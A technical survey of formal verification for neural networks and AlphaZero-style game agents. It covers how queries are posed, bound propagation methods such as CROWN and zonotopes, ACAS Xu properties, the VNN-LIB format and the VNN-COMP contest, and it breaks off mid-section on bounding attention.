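# Formal verification of neural networks and of game agents that use tree search

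## What is being verified and what counts as proof

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that every input in a stated set leads to an output with a stated property, or finding an input in the set for which the property fails. In testing, an engineer instead runs the network on many inputs and counts the mistakes. Several research groups build verification tools, and since 2020 they have compared them in a yearly contest, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition.

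Much of this work concerns image classifiers and small controllers. Programs that play board games pose a harder version of the same problem because the strongest learned players combine a large network with a search procedure, and the opponent sees only the move the two produce together.

### Networks and queries

A feedforward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b (a linear map, or strictly an affine one), then applies an activation function σ to the result. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

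z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_0 is the input and the last z is the output. Training sets the weights from examples, and verification then takes them as fixed. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z). A positive number passes through unchanged (the active case) and a negative one becomes zero (the inactive case).

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a network of linear maps and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space is divided into regions, and inside each region the network is a linear function. For example, a network that takes one input x and adds the outputs of two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), computes the absolute value of x, which has two linear pieces that meet at zero. Larger networks have far more pieces. With n ReLUs there are up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and Katz,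 Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that a solver that checks these combinations case by case can handle only very small networks.

The question put to a verifier, the verification query, has three ingredients: a network f, a set X of inputs and a set U of forbidden outputs. It asks:

Is there an x in X with f(x) in U?

A verification problem can be stated as whether any input x in a set X gives an output f(x) in a set U of disallowed outputs. Any such x is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds on X. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this form for networks that choose actions. Liu and colleagues instead define a set Y of allowed outputs and ask whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. The two versions are equivalent when U is everything outside Y.

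The standard example is local robustness, the property that a network's decision does not change within a stated distance of one given input. For an image x_0 that the network labels "cat", X might contain every image in which no pixel differs from x_0 by more than ε. U then contains every output in which some other label scores at least as high as "cat". For the absolute-value network, let X be the interval from −1 to 1. If U is "y is at least 1.5", no input in X produces an output in U, so the property holds. If U is "y is at least 0.5", x = 0.7 is a counterexample.

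### The answers a verifier can give

A verifier may return "holds", "violated" or "unknown", or it may run out of time. Both "unknown" and a timeout leave the query unresolved.

"Unknown" usually comes from approximation. The exact set of outputs that X can produce is hard to compute, so many tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it. In the absolute-value network, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1 when x lies between −1 and 1, so a crude calculation puts their sum, y, between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never both positive. If U is "y is at least 3", the crude range does not overlap U, which proves that no input in X produces an output in U. If U is "y is at least 1.5", the crude range overlaps U, and the tool returns "unknown" because it cannot determine whether any actual output lies in U.

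A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Liu and colleagues list termination as a separate requirement, meaning that the method always finishes after finitely many steps. A method with all three properties settles every query in principle, but it can take too long in practice, so complete tools also time out.

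The competition's scoring reflects these distinctions. Ladner and colleagues give 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer, so one error cancels the points from fifteen correct answers. "Violated" is easier to check than "holds", because anyone can run the network on a claimed counterexample and look at the output, whereas "holds" is a claim about every point of X. When tools disagree, the organisers therefore place the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation.

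Even when a sound verifier answers "holds", the result applies to a mathematical model of the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a standard language for queries, points out that networks normally run in finite-precision floating-point arithmetic, while solvers often treat them as functions on the real numbers. The proof may therefore be about a slightly different function from the one that runs.

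### Why a million passed tests do not settle it

Suppose X is a box in ten dimensions, and the inputs that break the property fill a smaller box one tenth as wide in each direction. The smaller box takes up one ten-billionth of X's volume, so a million random tests have about a 99.99% chance of all passing even though the property is false.

Passing a million tests supports a statistical claim, which is weaker than a proof. If the tests were drawn independently at random, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on inputs drawn the same way is below about three in a million. This bound is useful for a system whose inputs arrive at random, but it gives no protection against an opponent who chooses the input.

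Testers can do better than random sampling by running an adversarial attack, an algorithm that searches for an input on which the network fails. But an attack that finds nothing doesn't prove that no such input exists. *SoundnessBench* (2024) illustrates this with 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. The networks were trained to fail at the planted inputs and behave robustly on most others, so that standard attacks would not easily find the violations. The benchmark was designed to catch faulty verifiers, since any tool that claims to have proved a property that has a planted counterexample is wrong.

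Go programs can have flaws that nobody planted. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself and added two "meaningless" stones, chosen so that a stronger search judged the position essentially unchanged. In 58% of the games, they found a change that made KataGo, a widely used Go program, play a losing move. Amateur players who reviewed the examples confirmed that KataGo's move was obviously inferior in 90% of them. KataGo was running only 50 simulations per move, so the 58% figure does not describe the program at full strength. Still, the result shows that a long record of strong play does not rule out serious mistakes in slightly altered positions.

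Testing is proof only when it covers every input in the set X, which is sometimes feasible in board games. A Go board has 361 points, so there are at most 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways to add one black and one white stone to a given position. Running a network on all of them answers the query for that X. No number of tests can cover every point in a box of real-valued sensor readings.

### A game agent: network plus search

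The game agents in this report follow a design from two DeepMind programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) introduced AlphaGo Zero, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extended the design to chess and shogi as AlphaZero.

Both use a network that takes a position s and returns a pair (p, v). The vector p gives a probability for each move, and the number v estimates the outcome for the player to move. Earlier versions of AlphaGo computed these with two separate networks, a policy network and a value network, but here the two outputs, or "heads", share one body of layers.

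AlphaGo Zero's network is mostly of the kind described above. Its convolutions are linear maps, its batch normalisation is a fixed linear rescaling after training, and its activations are ReLUs. The value head ends in a different function, tanh, which maps its input to the range from −1 to 1. Since tanh preserves order and sign, a verifier can answer a query such as "can v fall below zero?" by checking the input to tanh.

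The agent does not simply play the move with the highest p. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Every move a from a position s in the tree carries a visit count N(s,a), an average value Q(s,a) and a prior probability P(s,a) copied from the network. One simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree, picking one move at each position by a fixed rule, until it reaches a leaf, a position it has not yet expanded.
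2. Expansion. It adds the legal moves from that leaf to the tree, with visit counts and values at zero.
3. Evaluation. It runs the network on the leaf. The probabilities p become the priors of the new moves, and v becomes the leaf's value.
4. Backup. It goes back up the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each Q to the mean of the values found below that move.

The rule in the selection step is a variant of one called PUCT. At position s the search takes the move with the largest

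Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s)/(1+N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant c. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a high probability, P(s,a). N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, so its square root raises the bonus for every move as the search goes on, while dividing by 1+N(s,a) lowers it for moves that have already had many visits.

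Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 1, N(s) is 100, and the favourite move has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.174. An untried move has Q = 0 and a score of ten times its prior, so it overtakes the favourite only if its prior is above about 1.7%. A good move with a tiny prior can therefore go unvisited for a long time. Lan and colleagues say KataGo made one of its blunders because the right move's prior was so small that 50 simulations did not reveal its worth.

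When the simulations are used up, the agent chooses a move by visit count, and in match play it takes the most visited one. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds. The move values that guide the search are averages of network estimates, whereas a classical chess program computes a minimax value, the result of best play by both sides down to the leaf positions it has examined. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps AlphaZero because the network's errors tend to cancel, while a minimax carries the largest error up to the root. This is a reason to expect good play, but it doesn't bound how wrong a single move can be.

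### Four objects of verification

Verifying a game agent that uses tree search may mean any of four things, and a proof about one does not carry over to the others.

The smallest thing to verify is the network alone, on one set of inputs. Here f is the policy or value network, X is a set of positions, and U is the set of outputs that favour a bad move or are wrong about who is winning. A proof covers every input in X and needs no model of how the game continues. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and rate its tools as the most mature. The obstacle is network size. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The main body of AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 39 layers of 19 × 19 × 256 ReLUs, about 3.6 million in total. The next six sections deal with the network on its own: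 how to write the property, bound the outputs, solve exactly and split hard cases, what network sizes are within reach, and how far the answer can be trusted. A seventh applies these methods to policy and value networks.

When a policy runs in a closed loop with its environment, each action changes the next input, so a safety proof must show that no run starting from any state in a set X_0 ever reaches an unsafe state. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still violate safety as errors build up over a long run. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the environment is modeled. In a board game, the rules give an exact model, but the opponent is also part of the environment, so a proof has to cover every legal reply. Verification therefore starts with single positions before moving to policies over many moves.

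The search code is an ordinary program that can be proved correct: with any network, it plays legal moves, keeps accurate counts and stores true averages. Correctness depends on small details. In the published PUCT formula, every move from a newly expanded position scores zero on the first selection because N(s) and all the Q values are still zero, so the tie-breaking rule determines the choice. And since v is an estimate for the player to move, the code must flip its sign at alternate levels of the tree. One can also prove theorems about the algorithm, such as convergence to the best move as the number of simulations grows without limit. Correct code will still play badly with a bad network. Proofs about search, including the use of search to prove who wins a position, come after the discussion of the closed loop.

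The last object to verify is the full agent, the network combined with search, which is what an opponent actually plays against. In a tournament, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's raw network at 3,055 Elo and the full program at 5,185, a gap so wide that little can be inferred about one from the other. The natural claim to prove is that, for every position in X, the agent does not choose a forbidden move after a fixed number of simulations. This claim is well-posed and concerns a finite computation, but 1,600 evaluations of the smaller network contain close to 5.8 billion ReLUs when written out in full, and earlier outputs determine which positions are evaluated later. AlphaGo Zero also rotates or reflects each leaf at random before evaluating it and runs its simulations on parallel threads, so the same position may not always produce the same move. A proof would have to fix the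 random transformations and the thread order in advance or cover every possibility.

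## Writing a property as a query

Engineers start with a requirement in ordinary language, such as "never report that all is clear when another aircraft is coming straight at us". A verifier can't check that sentence directly, so somebody has to decide which sensor readings count as "straight at us" and which outputs count as "all is clear". Any proof then covers only those readings and outputs.

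### One aircraft property in full

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to replace the table.

The system works from seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks runs. The other five are that network's inputs:

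- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and produces a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

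Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3 is the wish above: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". The input set X is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

The forbidden set U contains every output in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, so y_COC ≤ y_j for each of the four other advisories j. The solver proved the property for 42 networks in just under eight hours. The researchers left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be the right advice in those cases.

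The input set X covers far fewer situations than the informal requirement. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second from meeting. The proof does not cover an intruder at 3,000 feet. Angles in this system run from −π to π, and both ends of that range represent a head-on course, but X includes headings from 3.10 to π and omits their mirror images, from −π to −3.10.

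A property can also be too strict. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 did reveal a fault, because the network disagreed with the original lookup table, and the developers planned to fix this by retraining. The solver returned "violated" in both cases, so people who knew the system had to determine which violation was a fault.

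### The main kinds of property

Property 3 compares the outputs with one another over a box of inputs. Local robustness does the same, but the box surrounds one chosen input x_0:

for every x with ‖x − x_0‖∞ ≤ δ, label(f(x)) = label(f(x_0)).

Here ‖x − x_0‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. By repeating the query with different values of δ, a user can narrow down the distance at which robustness fails. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues found that this distance lies between 0.025 and 0.05. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness differently, requiring the output values to stay close together whatever the label. The two definitions can disagree because a tiny change in the scores can flip the label near a decision boundary, while far from one the scores can change a lot without changing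 the label.

An output-range property puts a fixed limit on an output:

for every x in X, l ≤ f_j(x) ≤ u.

ACAS Xu's property 1 sets only an upper limit, requiring the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

Monotonicity means that raising one input never lowers the output:

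if x_i ≤ x'_i and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x').

This matters, for example, for a network that estimates how many rows a database search will return, since loosening a search condition can't reduce the true number. The formula involves two runs of the same network, so a single box of inputs and a single output are not enough to state it. A comparison of two networks f and g has a similar form:

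for every x in X, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε.

Developers might want to check that a quantised network, which stores its weights in fewer bits, still behaves like the original.

Some properties cover the whole input space. Global robustness requires that

for all x and x' with ‖x − x'‖∞ ≤ δ, |f_j(x) − f_j(x')| ≤ ε for every output j.

Katz and colleagues encoded this with two side-by-side copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and could prove it only for small networks. It would be no use to demand equal labels everywhere. Any classifier that assigns more than one label has a boundary somewhere, and two inputs on either side of it can be as close as one likes. Confidence-based robustness gets round this by requiring a stable label only where the network is confident:

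if conf(f(x)) ≥ κ and ‖x − x'‖∞ ≤ δ, then label(f(x)) = label(f(x')).

Each of these formulas in effect begins with "for every", but a verification query searches for a single failure, so whoever writes the query has to negate the property, which is easy to get wrong. Property 3 fails only if "clear of conflict" is preferred to all four other outputs, so its forbidden set joins four inequalities with "and". Robustness fails if any other label scores at least as high as the original one, so it needs "or". The survey by Marzari and colleagues contains a mistake of this kind in its example of a robot facing an obstacle, where the set that should describe unsafe outputs instead contains the safe ones, in which turning left or right scores higher than driving forward.

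### VNN-LIB, and conditions hidden in the network

Most tools read queries in VNN-LIB, a text format that became the competition's standard in its second year. The file contains only the conditions. The network comes in a separate file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks. In version 1.0, X0, X1 and so on stand for the inputs and Y0, Y1 and so on for the outputs. If Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict", the forbidden set of property 3 takes one line:

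```
(assert (and (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y0 Y3) (<= Y0 Y4)))
```

A few more lines bound the inputs, and the tool searches for an input that satisfies every line.

Version 1.0 was easy to parse but limited. It had no official grammar, so different tools accepted slightly different dialects. It allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array, so users could not state monotonicity or equivalence directly. They also could not refer to hidden neurons. The format was also verbose; Cordeiro and colleagues note that the one-line formula for robustness grows to a couple of thousand lines for a classifier of small images.

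Benchmark authors worked around these limits by building the condition into the network, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce several of their descriptions. The LinearizeNN benchmark concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its authors wanted to show that the controller's output y stays close to a simple linear formula:

A·x + b + l ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + u.

These bounds depend on the input x, and the paper assumes that VNN-LIB cannot express such bounds. So it adds a skip connection that carries the inputs unchanged to the output side, followed by a linear layer that combines them with y. The query then only has to compare the new outputs with constants.

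Another benchmark, ml4acopf, uses a network that predicts solutions to a power-grid optimisation problem. It is meant to test how badly a prediction could break the grid's physical constraints, which involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB supports neither function, so the benchmark adds a second component that calculates each violation, and the query checks whether a violation can exceed a tolerance.

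Extra layers can also go before the network. To check a classifier on sheared images of handwritten digits, the developers of the verifier Marabou placed an image-generating network before the classifier and let X be a small ball of the generator's settings. "Every sheared version of this digit" then means every image the generator produces from those settings, so the property represents shearing only as accurately as the generator does.

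Roy and colleagues object that, with these tricks, the file under verification is no longer the file that runs in the product, and that a solver facing two merged copies of a network cannot reuse what it learns about one copy for the other. The substitution went further in one benchmark, which involved a database index that used a tree of networks with a switch that picked the next network. The benchmark's developers replaced the tree with a single larger network that they trained for the purpose.

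Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues set out in 2026, removes many of these obstacles. A query declares each network by name, with the type and shape of every input and output. The types include machine formats such as float32, and also "real", which explicitly allows a solver to ignore floating-point rounding. A query can name hidden layers and include several networks. The "equal-to" keyword marks two declarations as the same network, while "isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights, so that a solver can transfer bounds between them. To check monotonicity, an author declares a network and an equal copy, raises one input of the copy, keeps the other inputs equal, and asks whether the copy's output can be lower.

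Support for nonlinear conditions is less clear. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the improvements, but Roy and colleagues describe the arithmetic as unchanged from version 1.0. The published grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a query can multiply two variables. It has no sine or cosine, which means ml4acopf would still need its extra component. It also has no quantifiers. A query can test whether some failing input exists, but it can't directly express "for every attack there is some defence".

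All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 competition's regular track had a 2.0 version, though tools fell back on 1.0 for anything they did not recognise. Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in 2.0, including one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, both for ACAS Xu.

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that people should not have to write such files by hand. They describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let a user state a property once with "for every" and apply it to each item in a dataset. Vehicle also lets the user state how real-world quantities become network inputs. If a yes/no input is encoded as 0 or 1, the exact condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each "or" means verification takes much more computation, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A proof over the whole interval still covers the two real cases, but a counterexample at x = 0.97 describes a situation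 that can't occur. The same problem arises with board-game networks, since each point on a Go board either has a black stone or does not.

### safeNLP: a proof about boxes

In language, the input numbers are related much less directly to their meaning. For example, legislators have proposed requiring chatbots to admit to being machines when a user asks. To comply, a chatbot has to recognise the question, which people can phrase in countless ways. Part of the safeNLP benchmark addresses this problem, and the rest concerns medical queries.

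The benchmark is built from sentences of the kind the system must recognise, along with variants of each. Some variants have altered characters or words, and a language model called Vicuna rewrote others. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers (30 in this benchmark) meant to capture its meaning. Each original sentence has a box, the smallest in this 30-dimensional space that contains all its variants. The query is whether a small classifier with 128 ReLUs gives the correct label to every point in the box. The benchmark has 1,080 such queries, each with a time limit of 20 seconds.

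A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), who include the benchmark's proposers, say in *NLP Verification* that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. They call this the embedding gap. A new way to ask the question may also land outside every box, where the proof doesn't apply. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences, so a high success rate can mean that the regions are too small to be useful. In the paper's experiments, regions built around reworded sentences were verified more often than plain balls around single embeddings and covered new sentences better.

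A box can also contain sentences that should get a different label. Casadio and colleagues start with "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which Vicuna rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing leaves out the question of whether the other party is human. If its embedding falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will give it the same label as the original, which is incorrect. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, the model that computes the embeddings.

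### Can anyone specify "harmless"?

Failing to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine is a well-defined mistake. "Harmless" is much vaguer, and researchers disagree about whether a formal specification could ever capture it.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue for hardware that refuses to run a program unless it comes with a proof that it meets a specification written by humans. Finding proofs is hard, but untrusted AI systems could do it, because a simple program can check their proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification that refers to the model, and a verifier that connects the two. "Harmless" would then describe what happens in the modelled world, for example that the concentration of a toxin stays below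 some level, so no one would have to find a region of harmful outputs inside a network.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about a world model applies to symbols, and holds in the physical world only as far as the model and the measurements behind it are accurate. He thinks neither will be accurate enough for the threats that worry people most. For example, no model that could support a proof comes close to predicting what a DNA sequence will do to a human body.

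The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require a perfect world model. The model can represent its own uncertainty, so the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the specification can be narrow. But if the model omits a danger, the calculated probability won't account for it.

Later work on specification languages by Cordeiro and colleagues splits the proof of a whole program into three steps. The first shows that the network satisfies a property of its numerical inputs and outputs, the second that this implies a property of the real-world quantities the numbers represent, and the third that this in turn implies what the user wants from the program. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the first step easier to state, but the other two still depend on somebody defining what the numbers mean. The rules of a board game define this exactly. For aircraft, geometry and physics define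 it fairly well, although property 3 still covers less than a second of flight. For "harmless" in general, nobody has written down the final property, so the earlier steps have no definite goal. Dickson's objection is strong against attempts to verify harmlessness in general, but much weaker against narrow specifications.

Casadio and colleagues handle the second step by measuring the gap. They generate new rewordings to test how well the verified regions cover them, and they measure how often sentences with the wrong meaning fall inside those regions. The assurance for a chatbot then combines a proof about the classifier with test results about the language.

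## Bounding a network's outputs

Bound propagation is the least computationally demanding way to attempt a proof. It calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a network's outputs, layer by layer. If the resulting range doesn't overlap the forbidden set, the property is proved; otherwise the answer is "unknown". Tighter bounds prove more properties but usually take longer to compute.

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the methods easy to compare. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

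z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The property that y stays below 2.5 is true. Since x1 is at most 1, the first ReLU never outputs more than 1 + x2 and the second never more than 1 − x2, so y is at most 2. It equals 2 whenever x1 = 1. From here on, z is the input to a ReLU and h is its output, so h1 = ReLU(z1).

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation, stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and bias b lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*). A ReLU then turns a range from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The whole calculation takes about as much computation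 as running the network twice.

In the example, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2, so the bounds are 0 to 2 for h1 and h2, and 0 to 4 for y. These bounds do not prove the property. The output y can equal 4 only if h1 and h2 are both 2, which is impossible because h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. Separate ranges for h1 and h2 do not capture this conflict.

### Linear bounds

A better method bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, so that terms can cancel when neurons are added. Linear layers need no approximation. Neither does a ReLU whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero, since it is linear there. The difficulty is the unstable neuron, whose range has l < 0 < u. For such a neuron,

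αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and has slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. This is still above 2.5, so the answer remains "unknown". The same method does better on the absolute-value network from earlier, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with x between −1 and 1. Intervals gave an upper bound of 2, while the lines give (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, the true maximum.

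### Backward substitution through several layers

Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN extends this calculation to networks of any depth. Another group developed DeepPoly, which Baader and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to CROWN.

CROWN works backwards from the output. Suppose it already has a bound y ≤ a·h + d, where h lists the outputs of some ReLU layer, a lists their coefficients and d is a constant. The next steps are:

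1. Replace each h_i by a line in z_i. If the coefficient a_i is positive, use the upper line. If a_i is negative, use the lower line, since a smaller h_i then makes y larger. The bound is now linear in z.
2. Replace z by Wh′ + b, where h′ lists the outputs of the previous layer. This step is exact.
3. Repeat until only the inputs remain, which leaves a bound of the form y ≤ A·x + D.

If each input can move by at most ε from a centre x_0, the largest value of this expression is A·x_0 + D plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. A lower bound on y works the same way with the choice of lines reversed.

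Step 1 uses l and u for every unstable neuron, so CROWN first has to bound the neurons in earlier layers. It treats each neuron's input as the network's output and runs the same procedure.

To see two layers at work, add a neuron r = ReLU(y − 2) to the example. As y never exceeds 2, r is always 0. But the computed bounds say that y lies between 0 and 3 (taking α = 0 for the lower bound), so the input of the new neuron appears to range from −2 to 1. The neuron looks unstable, and its upper line has slope 1/3:

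r ≤ ((y − 2) + 2)/3 = y/3.

Substituting y ≤ x1 + 2 gives r ≤ (x1 + 2)/3 ≤ 1. Because of the slack in the first layer, this bound allows an output of 1 from a neuron that never fires.

Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's running time as O(m²n³) for a network with m layers of n neurons each, whereas exact solvers can take exponential time. On networks with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN certified a radius of local robustness in about a minute on one processor core. Its radii were up to 26% larger than those from Fast-Lin, an earlier method that requires the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. The radii were still small, averaging 0.00169 for a seven-layer classifier of colour photographs when each pixel could change independently.

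### Choosing the lower slope

Each unstable neuron has one best upper line but no single best lower line. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) calls every line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 a "tightest" lower bound, because no other valid line lies above it across the whole range. The paper proposes using one of these lines in every layer, but the slope must still be chosen.

CROWN sets α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example u and |l| are equal, so the rule picks α = 1. The lower bound is then y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≥ −2. That is a poor result, since a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative, and even interval arithmetic gives 0. With a general α the bound is

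y ≥ α(z1 + z2) = 2αx1 ≥ −2α,

which rises from −2 at α = 1 to −1 at α = 1/2 and to the exact minimum, 0, at α = 0.

A later method, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to adjust each neuron's slope α, repeatedly moving it in the direction that tightens the final bound. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the result is still sound. The best slopes depend on the property being verified. If the property were that y never falls below 2x1, which is also true, the lines would give y − 2x1 ≥ −2(1 − α)x1. The minimum of the right-hand side is −2 at α = 0 and 0, the exact value, at α = 1, so the better choice of α is the opposite of the one in the previous case.

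Adjusting α cannot help with the original property, because the upper bound y ≤ x1 + 2 contains no lower line. In deeper networks, lower lines enter upper bounds wherever a coefficient is negative. The slopes also affect the ranges of the hidden neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, optimises those intermediate bounds together with the final one.

### Zonotopes and star sets

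CROWN propagates linear bounds backwards to the input. Other tools work forwards through the network and store a shape that contains every possible output of each layer. Interval bounds form a box, which discards all relations between neurons. A zonotope keeps some of these relations by expressing each neuron's value as a sum of shared noise terms, each ranging from −1 to 1.

In the example, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Then z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2, and the shared terms record that the two cannot both equal 2. At an unstable ReLU, the zonotope encloses the graph between two parallel lines, here z/2 and z/2 + 1, and a new noise term covers the space between them:

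h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2

h2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2

Their sum is y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound matches CROWN's. The lower bound is −1 because the lines are parallel, so α must equal the upper slope, 1/2. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identifies this restriction as the difference between zonotope methods and the more flexible CROWN and DeepPoly.

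The computation a zonotope requires grows with its number of noise terms. Each unstable neuron adds one, and every later layer needs a coefficient for each combination of noise term and neuron. Computing these coefficients involves large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools built this way, CORA and PyRAT. CORA has also used polynomial zonotopes, in which noise terms can multiply each other, so the shape can curve and follow the true output set more closely. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists this version.

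A star set also represents neurons as sums of shared variables, but it allows any linear inequalities among the variables, not just a range for each one. It can therefore keep all three sides of the triangle around an unstable ReLU: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h below the upper line. In the example, this gives a range from 0 to 3, which combines the best lower and upper bounds so far.

Computing a bound from a star set requires solving a linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, and a tool may need to solve two for every neuron. A tool can also make the analysis exact by splitting the star set at each unstable neuron into one star for z ≥ 0 and one for z ≤ 0. The example then needs up to four stars, and their outputs together range from 0 to 2, which proves the property. But the number of stars can double with every unstable neuron. According to Kaulen and colleagues,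 the tool NNV therefore tries approximations that need less computation first, and runs the exact analysis only when those fail. When a property is false, the exact analysis can return the complete set of inputs that violate it.

### Softmax, attention and depth

Activations other than ReLU need their own bounding lines. The curves of tanh and sigmoid bend upwards for inputs below zero and downwards for inputs above it. On a range above zero, the line joining the ends of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above it. On a range below zero, the reverse is true. If the range includes zero, Zhang and colleagues draw a line from one end of the curve that is tangent to it on the other side of zero.

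Attention, the main operation in a Transformer, is harder. It multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, turns the results into weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to average other numbers that depend on the input too. A product pq is not linear, but linear bounds follow from the ranges of p and q. If p is at least l_p and q is at least l_q, then (p − l_p)(q − l_q) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

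pq ≥ l_p·q + l_q·p − l_p·l_q.

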